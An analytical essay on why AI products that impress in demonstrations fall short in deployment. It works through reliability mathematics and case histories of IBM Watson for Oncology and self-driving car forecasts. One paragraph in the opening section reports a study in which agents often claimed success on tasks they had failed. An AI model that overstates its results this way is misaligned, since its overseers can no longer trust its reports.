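# From Demonstration to Deployment: What the Retreats of Flagship AI Products Show About Reliability

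## What a demonstration shows and what a deployed product must do

Since the early 2010s, the makers of several well-known AI products have shown them working, promised them to customers, and later withdrawn them, sold them, postponed them by years or kept them going in a much smaller form. The products had little else in common. One recommended cancer treatments, while others drove cars, read photographs of the retina, took drive-through orders or operated a web browser for their users.

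An assistant that works in a demonstration can still prove unreliable as a product, partly because customers use it many more times. On stage, it has to handle a request correctly once. If it gets four out of five requests right, a customer who makes one request a day will see 73 of them go wrong in a year.

### Capability and reliability

A demonstration is any showing of a system under conditions its makers chose. Staged events, videos, pilots and benchmark results (scores on a fixed set of test tasks) all count. Deployment is routine use by people who did not build the system, on whatever inputs arrive, with real consequences. A retreat is a public withdrawal, sale, long delay or narrowing of a product after its maker promised or launched it.

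A demonstration is good evidence of capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. Deployment also needs reliability, which covers how consistently and predictably the system does the task across repeated runs and varied conditions, and how bad its failures are. Either can be high while the other is low. A pocket calculator, for example, has very little capability but almost perfect reliability.

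This broad sense of reliability comes from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other software or the world. The paper divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and bounded harm, and measures these with twelve metrics. Average accuracy doesn't show most of this. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks has the same score as one that fails on a random tenth, but users can learn to work around the first agent's failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which an agent is reliable if it succeeds every time it repeats the same task. This is much easier to calculate with, but it counts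 a misspelt name and a deleted database as the same failure.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let p be the probability that a system succeeds on one attempt at a task. Assume that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives the chance that at least one succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

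The chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.8 and k = 5, the chance of at least one success is 99.97%, and the chance that all five attempts succeed is 33%. A presenter who can retry or edit the film needs only one success, but a customer who relies on the product once every working day needs all five in a week. Over a month of twenty working days, the chance that it works every time drops to about 1%.

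The first measure comes from code generation, where it makes sense because a programmer with automatic tests can discard the programs that fail. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counted a programming problem as solved if any of the k programs that a model wrote passed the tests. A shop can't discard a refund sent to the wrong person, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service. They had agents handle requests from simulated customers and then compared the final state of the database with the correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but on only about 25% in all eight of eight runs.

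That second figure is bad, but it is far better than the formula's prediction of about 2% (0.61^8), because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves four-fifths of its tasks and never solves the rest, its average success rate, pass@5 and pass^5 are all 80%, since repetition changes nothing. Real agents fall between this extreme and the independent case. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, pass^k is at least p^k, and pass@k is at most the value given by its own formula.

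In practice, the departures are large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of an agent on operations research problems, such as scheduling. The formula columns below apply the average success rate as if it held for every task.

| Agent and test | Attempts (k) | One attempt | At least one success: measured | Formula | All succeed: measured | Formula |
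|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, software repair (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, software repair (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, easy problems (*ORAgentBench*) | 3 | 39.6% | 56% | 78% | 22% | 6% |

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same thing in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. When a system attempted the same task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

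So a customer whose daily task is in the group that the system always solves will succeed far more often over a year than p^k suggests, while a customer whose task is outside that group gets nothing, even after retrying. Being able to choose a task from that group probably helps a presenter more than being able to retry. Even a measured pass^k overstates the product's reliability, because researchers rerun a fixed list of tasks while customers keep bringing new ones.

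Small samples also make pass^8 hard to estimate. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes the distance between the two measures as the gap between "works in a demo" and "works in production", gives an agent with eight successes in ten trials a pass^8 of only 2.2%. This is because there are 45 ways to pick eight trials out of ten, and only one of them contains no failure. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, its pass^8 would be 17%, and ten trials are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth.

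### How errors build up over a long task

The same multiplication applies inside a single task. If a task has 20 steps, every step has to be right, and the steps fail independently, then 95% success per step gives 0.95^20, or about 36%, for the whole task. A product can therefore fail most of the time even if its accuracy would look excellent in a demonstration of one step. Success on the whole task rises to about 82% at 99% per step, and to about 98% at 99.9%. Even at 99% per step, a task with 69 or more steps is more likely to fail than succeed.

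*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies this idea to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would then reach a 99% success rate only on tasks shorter than a minute.

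A constant failure rate implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after new fits suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. The number that matters for deployment is the length of task an agent can do with 99% success, and it is close to unknown, since two curves that fit the data about equally well gave estimates that differed by a factor of twenty.

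The fall in risk may not be real. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even when the risk within each task is constant or rising. Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available reasoning models, which did the same opening steps less accurately when the task had twice as many steps in total. Longer lists of data in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. The task was artificial, so the size of the drop may not carry over to office work, but the result is a reason to distrust any forecast for longer tasks that simply multiplies accuracy measured on short ones.

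Error recovery, by contrast, raises the success rate. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four mistakes in five. Then only 1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. METR's researchers saw newer models adapt to their mistakes where an older one repeated the failed action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when recovery fails, using a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover, but it suggests that many failures were avoidable with information already available.

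The result changes again when errors share a cause. If a misread instruction ruins all 20 steps in one run out of twenty, and every other run is perfect, average accuracy per step is still 95%, but 95% of runs succeed. Every step in the failed run is wrong.

### Nines, and how many a product needs

Engineers count reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Someone who uses a product once a day would see a failure every ten days at one nine and every two or three years at three nines. A company that handles a million requests a day would still have a thousand failures daily at three nines.

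The number of nines a system needs depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose the system succeeds with probability p, each success brings a benefit v, and each failure does harm c. Running it without supervision is worthwhile only if p·v exceeds (1 − p)·c, which means p must be above c/(v + c). When the harm is nine times the benefit, the system needs a 90% success rate to break even. At 99 times it needs 99%, and at 999 times, 99.9%. Each tenfold increase in harm therefore requires roughly one more nine. A failure does little harm when the system is drafting a reply that the user can delete. It can do far more in aviation, where, as Rabanser and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or nine nines for each hour in the air. In a 2025 interview that Zabihi (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, who used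 to lead AI work at Tesla, likewise said that tasks like self-driving have "a very large demo-to-product gap" because "the cost of failure is too high".

The reliability a product needs also depends on whether someone checks its output. If an agent is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches nine in ten of its errors, only 1% of cases end in an error. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants could spread despite imperfect reliability because people check their work, and that an agent with 90% success may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. But the reviewer has to read everything, including the 90% that was correct, so the arrangement is worthwhile only where checking takes much less effort than doing the work. Sometimes the maker employs the reviewers and the user never learns of them. A demonstration then shows what the machine and the reviewers can do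 together.

The agent's own report is a poor substitute for a reviewer. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared 16 models on clean tasks and on versions with several added hazards, such as faulty tools and planted instructions. Agents overstated their results in 27% of the clean runs and 61% of the hazardous ones. In most runs that ended in the wrong state, the agent still reported success.

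Deployment also requires more than reliability. In the guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish building a model from building a product, and the time users need to learn the product from the slower changes organisations and laws have to make. A system that is 99.999% reliable is still useless to a hospital if it cannot read the hospital's records. Demonstrations usually show none of the integration cost, which is the work and money needed to connect a system to existing data, software, staff routines, partners and rules.

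### What a set of famous cases can tell

The cases that follow are famous, and most of them are retreats. Records left by journalists, regulators, researchers and sometimes the companies themselves show, often in detail, how particular products failed or recovered. These cases alone cannot establish how often AI products fail. That would require counting everything that companies demonstrated and promised over the same years, including the products that worked without attracting much notice and those that disappeared before anyone wrote about them. Ten retreats would mean a failure rate of 50% if there were twenty launches, but 0.5% if there were two thousand.

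## Watson for Oncology: from a quiz show to cancer wards

The earliest of these cases began in February 2011, when Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, beat two past champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television. IBM soon announced that it would apply the system to medicine. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, medicine looked at the time like a series of logical inferences from data, which Watson seemed to be good at. By 2017 the company was selling hospitals on five continents a cancer adviser called Watson for Oncology, which shared the quiz system's name but drew its treatment advice from another source.

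### What the quiz tested

The match was a hard test of a narrow skill. A *Jeopardy!* clue is a sentence or two, often with wordplay, that points to a fact the contestant must name within seconds. Each clue has an accepted answer, which can usually be found in an encyclopaedia or a newspaper, and the contestant gets no information beyond the clue. A contestant who is unsure can stay silent, and a wrong guess loses some money but doesn't end the game.

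An oncologist choosing a treatment works under very different conditions. The facts about the patient are scattered through notes that several people wrote in their own shorthand. For many patients, no trial has settled which treatment is best, so good specialists disagree. A treatment that the evidence supports can still be useless because the patient is too frail for it or the insurer won't pay. Doctors learn how the patient fared only months or years later, and they never learn what another drug would have done.

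The win was therefore good evidence that software could find a known fact in a large body of text. It provided little evidence about whether software could read a hospital record, and almost none about how to rank treatments when experts disagreed.

### The project at MD Anderson

The first obstacle was reading patients' records. In June 2012, MD Anderson Cancer Center, a University of Texas hospital in Houston, signed a contract with IBM for a system called the Oncology Expert Advisor. The system was meant to take in medical literature, research data and patients' records, and give oncologists in ordinary practice advice as good as MD Anderson's own. The hospital spent $62.1 million on it, according to *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (The Cancer Letter, 2017), and never used it to treat patients.

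University auditors published their findings in January 2017. The trade magazine CIO reported that almost $40 million had gone to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without the university board's approval. The hospital and IBM had extended their contract twelve times. The project had started with one group of blood disorders, expanded to five types of leukaemia eight months later, and added lung cancer two years after that. IBM stopped supporting the pilot system on 1 September 2016, and its agreement with the university prohibited using the system to treat patients.

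Lynda Chin, the scientist who led the project until 2015, later described the work to STAT, a medical news site. STAT's 2017 investigation, which also appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, is the fullest public account of Watson's use in medicine. Chin's team spent many hours on the acronyms, errors and shorthand in medical records, and Chin said that teaching a machine to read them was "a lot harder than anyone thought". In 2016 the hospital replaced its records system, ClinicStation, with a commercial one, Epic. Nobody updated the adviser to work with Epic, so any progress it had made in reading the old records was of no use for new patients.

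The auditors looked only at contracts, purchasing and compliance, and expressly declined to judge the science or the system's abilities, though people often cite the audit as proof that Watson gave bad advice. Selanikio's *The Shaming of Watson* quotes a favourable passage from the audit, in which the hospital's oncology staff said that internal pilot tests on lung cancer had reached an accuracy near 90%, but that the system needed significant updating before further testing. In Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, Chin insisted that the adviser was a technical success. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reports that IBM told Forbes much the same and added that the hospital could probably have deployed it.

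Both had an obvious interest in that verdict, though nothing in the audit contradicts them. The pilot figure is evidence of capability, but the hospital lacked a system that worked with its current records and had passed enough testing for doctors to rely on it. It is unclear whether more time would have produced one, and it will probably remain so. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, wrote that the project's goals had shifted so often, and its paperwork was so incomplete, that nobody could determine whether the revised milestones had been met.

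### How Watson for Oncology produced its advice

Watson for Oncology was a separate product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and began selling around 2014.

First, someone described the patient to the software. This task had held up the MD Anderson team, and people still did most of it. At the South Korean hospital studied in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), doctors entered the patient's age, sex, medical history, cancer stage, earlier chemotherapy, number of lymph nodes examined, genetic test results and several other items. IBM said that the software could extract much of this from written records, but a clinician had to verify what it found, and connecting it to a hospital's records was expensive. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes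 a week typing.

The software then sorted the possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange) and "not recommended" (red). Finally, it attached journal articles and other background to support each option.

Watson's ranking of treatments came from doctors. Kim and colleagues describe the candidate treatments as drawn from American guidelines and Memorial Sloan Kettering's data, and say a confidential algorithm ranked them. STAT's reporters found that the recommendations rested entirely on training by a couple of dozen physicians at that one hospital. This training taught the software which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred, and did not use outcomes, such as which patients had lived longer. The literature search supplied supporting articles afterwards, which made it look as though Watson had read the literature and drawn a conclusion, as it had seemed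 to do on television.

STAT's reporters sat in on one training session, in which three oncologists and five IBM engineers worked on bladder cancer. The group discussed what to advise when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist pointed out that not every decision had a trial to support it and wondered whether an option should be green without evidence, but the group had to choose colours and did so.

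Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, was unapologetic about building in the hospital's bias, because he considered long experience the next best thing to randomised trials. He had a point, since a general physician who has never seen a rare cancer would be glad to know what a New York specialist would do. But a green label looked the same whether the advice rested on a large trial or a local habit, and the articles beside it could mislead. Taewoo Kang, a surgeon in Busan, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose breast cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and displayed as support a study of patients whose cancer had reached them. The advice and the literature came from separate processes, so mismatches like this are not very surprising.

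Some of the patients in the training were also imaginary. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* summarises internal IBM documents from 2017, according to which engineers and doctors had trained the software on just a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data. However, Kim and colleagues mention thousands of real cases from Memorial Sloan Kettering, and the bladder cancer team planned to add real cases after its first sessions, so the mixture may have differed from one cancer to another. Invented patients have only the complications their authors thought of, which may not include the second illnesses, unusual earlier treatments or missing test results that real patients arrive with. Each combination of such complications is rare, but a busy clinic sees at least one of these rare combinations every week.

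Keeping the advice current took more of the same labour. After nearly six years of work, the software covered seven types of cancer. An IBM executive told The ASCO Post that training Watson on a new cancer now took about 30 days, down from six to nine months. But Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, called updating it "a struggle". After one conference presentation, treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week, and his team then had to add the new literature and cases.

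Some buyers did not know how the system worked. A doctor at Jupiter told patients they were getting a worldwide consultation, and the head of a New Jersey hospital group believed the database held treatment results from around the world. The advice was largely the opinion of one institution, and hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for it.

### The Manipal study

IBM had not run a clinical trial of the product. Most of the public evidence came from concordance studies, which measure how often the software's treatment recommendations match those of a hospital's doctors.

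The best-known study is from Manipal Hospital in Bangalore, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's 2016 recommendations for 638 breast cancers with those made between 2014 and 2016 by the hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who decide on treatment together. A case counted as agreement if Watson listed the board's choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration". New treatments had come into use since the earliest decisions, so the board then did a blinded second review of every case on which it had disagreed with Watson. After the review, the two agreed on 93% of cases. Three of the eleven authors worked for IBM's Watson Health division, and a fourth had retired from IBM Research.

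Agreement with the board's original decisions was 73%. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, argues that only this lower figure can be trusted. The board re-examined only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so the review could not lower the score.

Watson and the board first agreed on 73% of the 638 cases, or about 466. The board then reviewed only the 172 disagreements, and some 128 of these became agreements, which raised the score to 93%. If the board had also reviewed the other 466 cases and moved away from Watson's advice in one out of ten, the final score would have been about 86%. Some of the changes may not reflect new science. Panels are not perfectly consistent, so when a panel reviews only the cases where it differed from someone, some of the disagreements will disappear by chance.

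IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a company post about an earlier version of the results, presented the rise as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. That could be partly true, but the study's design cannot separate this explanation from the others.

The researchers also defined agreement generously. Of the board's original decisions, only 46% were in Watson's "recommended" group. The rest of the 73% agreement came from the "for consideration" list, and Coiera could not find out how long that list was. A match would be much less impressive if the list had ten options than if it had two. Two senior trainees read each record and entered the data by hand, and nobody checked whether they would have coded the same patient the same way. The study left out four rare types of breast cancer because Watson had no training on them.

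Even so, the software listed a specialist board's choice among its acceptable options in 73% of cases, so it contained a fair amount of oncology knowledge. But the study could not show how the product would perform in another hospital.

### The same software in other countries

Other hospitals soon reported their own figures. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology. Their tables show rates of agreement with doctors from 11.9% to 95.8%, although their summary gives the lowest rate as 23.2%. Both extremes in the tables come from a single study in China, in which Watson matched the doctors for 5 of 42 patients with stomach cancer and 23 of 24 with ovarian cancer.

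South Korea produced some of the most informative results, many of them at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in Incheon. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with that of the hospital's specialists for 656 patients with colon cancer. Kim and colleagues made the same comparison for 69 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, and *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) did so for 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer. In an American study, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer experts chose treatments for 88 patients, which gave 223 decisions in all. The table sets these results beside the Indian figures and those of a larger Chinese study of breast cancer from the 2026 review.

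| Study | Country and cancer | Cases | In Watson's "recommended" group | Including "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coiera, on the original decisions at Manipal | India, breast | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| Somashekhar and colleagues, after the second review | India, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, colon | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | South Korea, colon and rectum | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
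| Choi and colleagues | South Korea, stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Chinese study in Wu and colleagues | China, breast | 1,301 | 25.1% | 69.4% |
| *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* | United States, breast | 88 | 78.5% | 87.9% |

In the Asian studies, the doctors' choice was one of Watson's "recommended" treatments in a quarter to just under two-thirds of cases. The three American experts chose a recommended treatment much more often. One of them, who had once practised at Memorial Sloan Kettering, did so 84% of the time, against 75% for the others. With so few doctors, this difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the software had learned that hospital's preferences.

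The overall agreement rate also depends on which cancers a hospital treats. According to Korea Biomedical Review, Konyang University Hospital in South Korea reported overall agreement of more than 90%, but only 50% in stomach cancer, which is more common in Korea than in the West. Of its 279 cases, 12 were stomach cancers and 142 were breast cancers. A larger share of stomach cancers would have lowered the overall rate without any change in the software.

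Lee and colleagues' study gives the clearest evidence that concordance depended on which drugs local insurance covered. During the study period, South Korea's national insurance began to pay for biologic drugs, a newer class of cancer treatment. Among patients with metastatic disease, Watson agreed with the specialists in 64.2% of cases before the change and in 20.3% after it, because Korean doctors had started to prescribe the newer drugs while Watson kept ranking older chemotherapy first.

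Insurance could also keep patients from getting a drug that both Watson and the specialists recommended. Kim and colleagues mention that some patients with advanced rectal cancer received an older chemotherapy instead of the recommended regorafenib, because regorafenib was expensive and the insurer didn't cover it. In China, a study of 102 patients with metastatic breast cancer found only 27.5% agreement between Watson and the doctors. About two-fifths of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs that doctors there could not yet prescribe.

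The Korean specialists in Kim and colleagues' study followed American guidelines in 97.1% of cases, but chose a treatment from Watson's "recommended" group in only 46.4%. Neither side was necessarily wrong when they differed, because the guidelines often list several acceptable treatments. Watson put newer drugs first less often than the Koreans did, and it did not recommend oxaliplatin, a common drug, for patients over 70 because of the nerve damage it can cause.

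At Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and dropped the project. The head of the centre that includes its oncology department complained that the software gave too much weight to American studies. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* argued that low agreement rates reflected local guidelines and drug supply, and that a second opinion from New York could still be useful. The company also let hospitals add their own treatments, but Nan Chen, who managed the programme at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, told STAT's reporters that doctors saw little point in teaching Watson their own guidelines so that it could repeat them back.

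### Why agreement is not benefit

Chen's complaint applies to concordance in general. Suppose a hospital's doctors choose the best available treatment for 90 patients out of 100. Software that agrees with them every time will repeat all ten of their mistakes. Software that agrees with them 90 times could be right about all 100 patients, if it corrects every mistake, or about only 80, if it repeats the ten mistakes and adds ten of its own. Patients in such a hospital can benefit only when the software differs from the doctors, the software is right, and the doctors follow its advice, but concordance studies count all of those cases as failures.

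A few researchers did look at survival. Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, studied 175 Chinese patients and found that those whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer. In another Chinese study, of 235 patients with stomach cancer, average survival was 30.0 months with matching treatment and 16.4 months without it. On their face, these large differences are the best evidence in the product's favour.

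These results could also appear if Watson had no effect. Doctors tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail or the disease is far advanced, and such patients die sooner whatever treatment they receive. In Mao and colleagues' data, agreement was lower in the later stages of the disease, and Wu and colleagues warn of confounding for this reason. Adjusting for the recorded stage only partly solves the problem, because doctors notice things about their patients that are not in the data.

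A trial could have tested whether Watson's advice helped patients by showing it to the doctors of some patients, chosen at random, and comparing everyone's outcomes. Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy health chief until August 2017, told STAT that this was unnecessary, since nobody had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers either. The comparison is weak because a parachute's effect is enormous and immediately visible, while one chemotherapy regimen may beat another by a few months in some patients and do worse in others. Doctors cannot see that kind of difference without a trial. Concordance was far quicker to measure than patient outcomes, and hospitals were already buying Watson.

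The case for Watson was stronger in places with few specialists. Manipal's tumour board could discuss only one in six of its cases. In the American study, breast cancer experts chose no differently after seeing Watson's advice, but among doctors with little experience of the disease, the share whose choices matched the software's rose from 62.5% to 87.9%. Chen's hospital group also used a modified version at a hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, that had no oncologist. The generalists there followed the software nearly 100% of the time, and Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital, thought the benefit to patients was immense.

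Watson for Oncology may have helped hospitals that had no specialists, since specialist advice from abroad could easily be better than none. But nobody at these hospitals could notice a bad recommendation, so their patients, who had the most to gain from the software, were also the least protected from its mistakes.

### The slides of 2017 and the end of the product

IBM already knew of some mistakes. In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Norden had presented inside the company in June and July 2017. In the opening of that report, reprinted in KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, STAT wrote that IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while the company was promoting the product around the world. According to the slides, the errors arose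 because Watson was trained on a handful of hypothetical patients and relied on a few specialists' opinions. Norden was also among the IBM staff who co-wrote the Manipal paper, which appeared the February after his presentations.

The example that drew the most attention concerned a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) reports that Watson recommended a drug that can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage. Any oncologist would probably have caught this. A product can easily show high agreement with doctors and still give dangerous advice, because a concordance score gives a harmless difference of opinion and a potentially fatal recommendation the same weight. The slides list examples without giving the total number of recommendations, so they do not establish how common the dangerous ones were.

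In a statement quoted by Healthcare Dive, IBM replied that the product now covered 13 cancers and had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. The company said it had issued 11 software releases in the past year, which included national guidelines for several cancers. The releases answer the complaint that the software had stood still, but the statement does not address whether the advice was safe, because the number of patients measures sales.

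*Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reports that no patients were harmed. That is easy to believe of hospitals where oncologists read every recommendation before acting on it, but it is less reassuring for a hospital without oncologists. As of late 2017, IBM had not completed any studies of the product's effect on patients.

The commercial retreat was already under way. In August 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had halted or shrunk their Watson projects (reposted in Low, 2018). It said the tools had often added little value and had sometimes been inaccurate. IBM accused the newspaper of distorting and ignoring facts. A year earlier, Watson Health had employed 7,000 people, and IBM had described health care as a $200 billion market. IBM eventually gave up Watson for Oncology,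 and in 2022 it sold Watson Health's assets.

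## Self-driving cars: missed dates, retreats and eventual service

Hospitals could not easily tell whether Watson had helped a patient, so a weak product could sell for years. Bad driving is much harder to overlook. Self-driving car companies also impressed specialists with their demonstrations, but they missed nearly every date they gave for putting the cars into service. By the end of 2026, however, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, was selling rides in cars with nobody at the wheel in more than a dozen American cities.

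### Good demonstrations from 1986 onwards

Cars drove themselves in demonstrations long before anyone could buy a ride in one. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986, and by 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team had run a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people only began to see such cars as practical in 2007, with the last of three races organised by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. No vehicle finished the first race, across the Mojave Desert in 2004, and five finished the second in 2005. The third, the Urban Challenge, took place in a mock town, where the cars had to deal with each other and with human drivers.

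Google revealed in 2010 that it had been testing cars on public roads, with a person behind the wheel who took over in difficult moments. By about 2014, those moments were rare enough that a whole ride could pass without one. A friend at the Google project arranged a drive around Palo Alto for Andrej Karpathy, who called it "a perfect drive" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The ride convinced him that the technology was very close, but his years at Tesla, from 2017 to 2022, left him "very unimpressed by demos".

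He had good reason to be impressed in 2014, since he rode in the car on ordinary streets in ordinary traffic. But it was one trip in a suburb the company knew well.

### The promises and what became of them

One of the oldest forecasts is also the most carefully worded. In November 2010 the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued on Twitter with the writer Ryan Avent, who believed his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) sets out the terms of their $500 wager. Avent would win if, on his daughter's sixteenth birthday in 2026, a person with no licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, and sleep until it got there. The car had to be generally available to customers, and nobody could help guide it, from inside or remotely.

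On those terms Lee appears to have won. Robotaxi companies in 2026 sold rides only within separate metropolitan areas, and their cars still got help from remote staff, which the bet also ruled out. Lee's reasoning has aged fairly well too. He expected trouble with bad weather, the gap between a prototype and a commercial product, and the fact that a crash is much worse than a dropped phone call. He was too pessimistic about the law, because he thought serious policy debate would wait until the cars were about as safe as people, and many states legislated well before that. He also doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s. The trip to Philadelphia was still not possible, but Phoenix residents could hail a driverless car years before the bet came due.

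Companies were much bolder. According to the engineer Steven Shladover, in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, almost every major carmaker and technology company was predicting widespread deployment by 2020 at the peak of the excitement around 2016. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, checked 21 industry forecasts that a website had collected by March 2017. Twelve had passed their dates, and none of those had come true. The broadest count comes from Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, who searched for American timelines published up to September 2022 by companies, government bodies and researchers. No forecast of mass deployment from any of the groups had been met, and companies had been the most optimistic. Their sample of company forecasts was not systematic,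 because there were too many to collect, but a fuller sample would probably not make the companies' record look much better.

Not everyone believed the announcements. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because almost everyone he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars said that figure seemed crazy. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), written in the month he lost, Christiano blamed the impression of wild optimism on company valuations, vague headlines and "Elon Musk saying things". His explanation is consistent with the other counts, because a chief executive who names an early date may attract investors and engineers and loses little by being wrong, while an engineer who has bet $100 has a reason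 to be careful.

The table sets some of the best-known dated statements beside what had happened when they came due.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avent, 2010 | His daughter would not need to learn to drive by 2026 | Lee appears to have won the bet |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015 | The team aimed to have cars ready before his son, then 11, reached driving age around 2020 | Driverless rides in one suburban area near Phoenix |
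| Ford, 2016 | A car without a steering wheel in commercial ride-hailing by 2021 | None; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by then |
| GM, 2017 | Driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Missed; GM's subsidiary Cruise carried its first public riders without a driver in 2022 |
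| Musk, 2019 | One million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Zero, by Brooks's count |
| Musk, December 2020 | Full autonomy in 2021 | Missed |
| Christiano, 2016 | Even odds of ten US cities by July 2023 | One clear case, Phoenix |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 | Correct; Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Christiano, July 2023 | Ten of the 50 largest US cities in about two and a half years | Roughly right |

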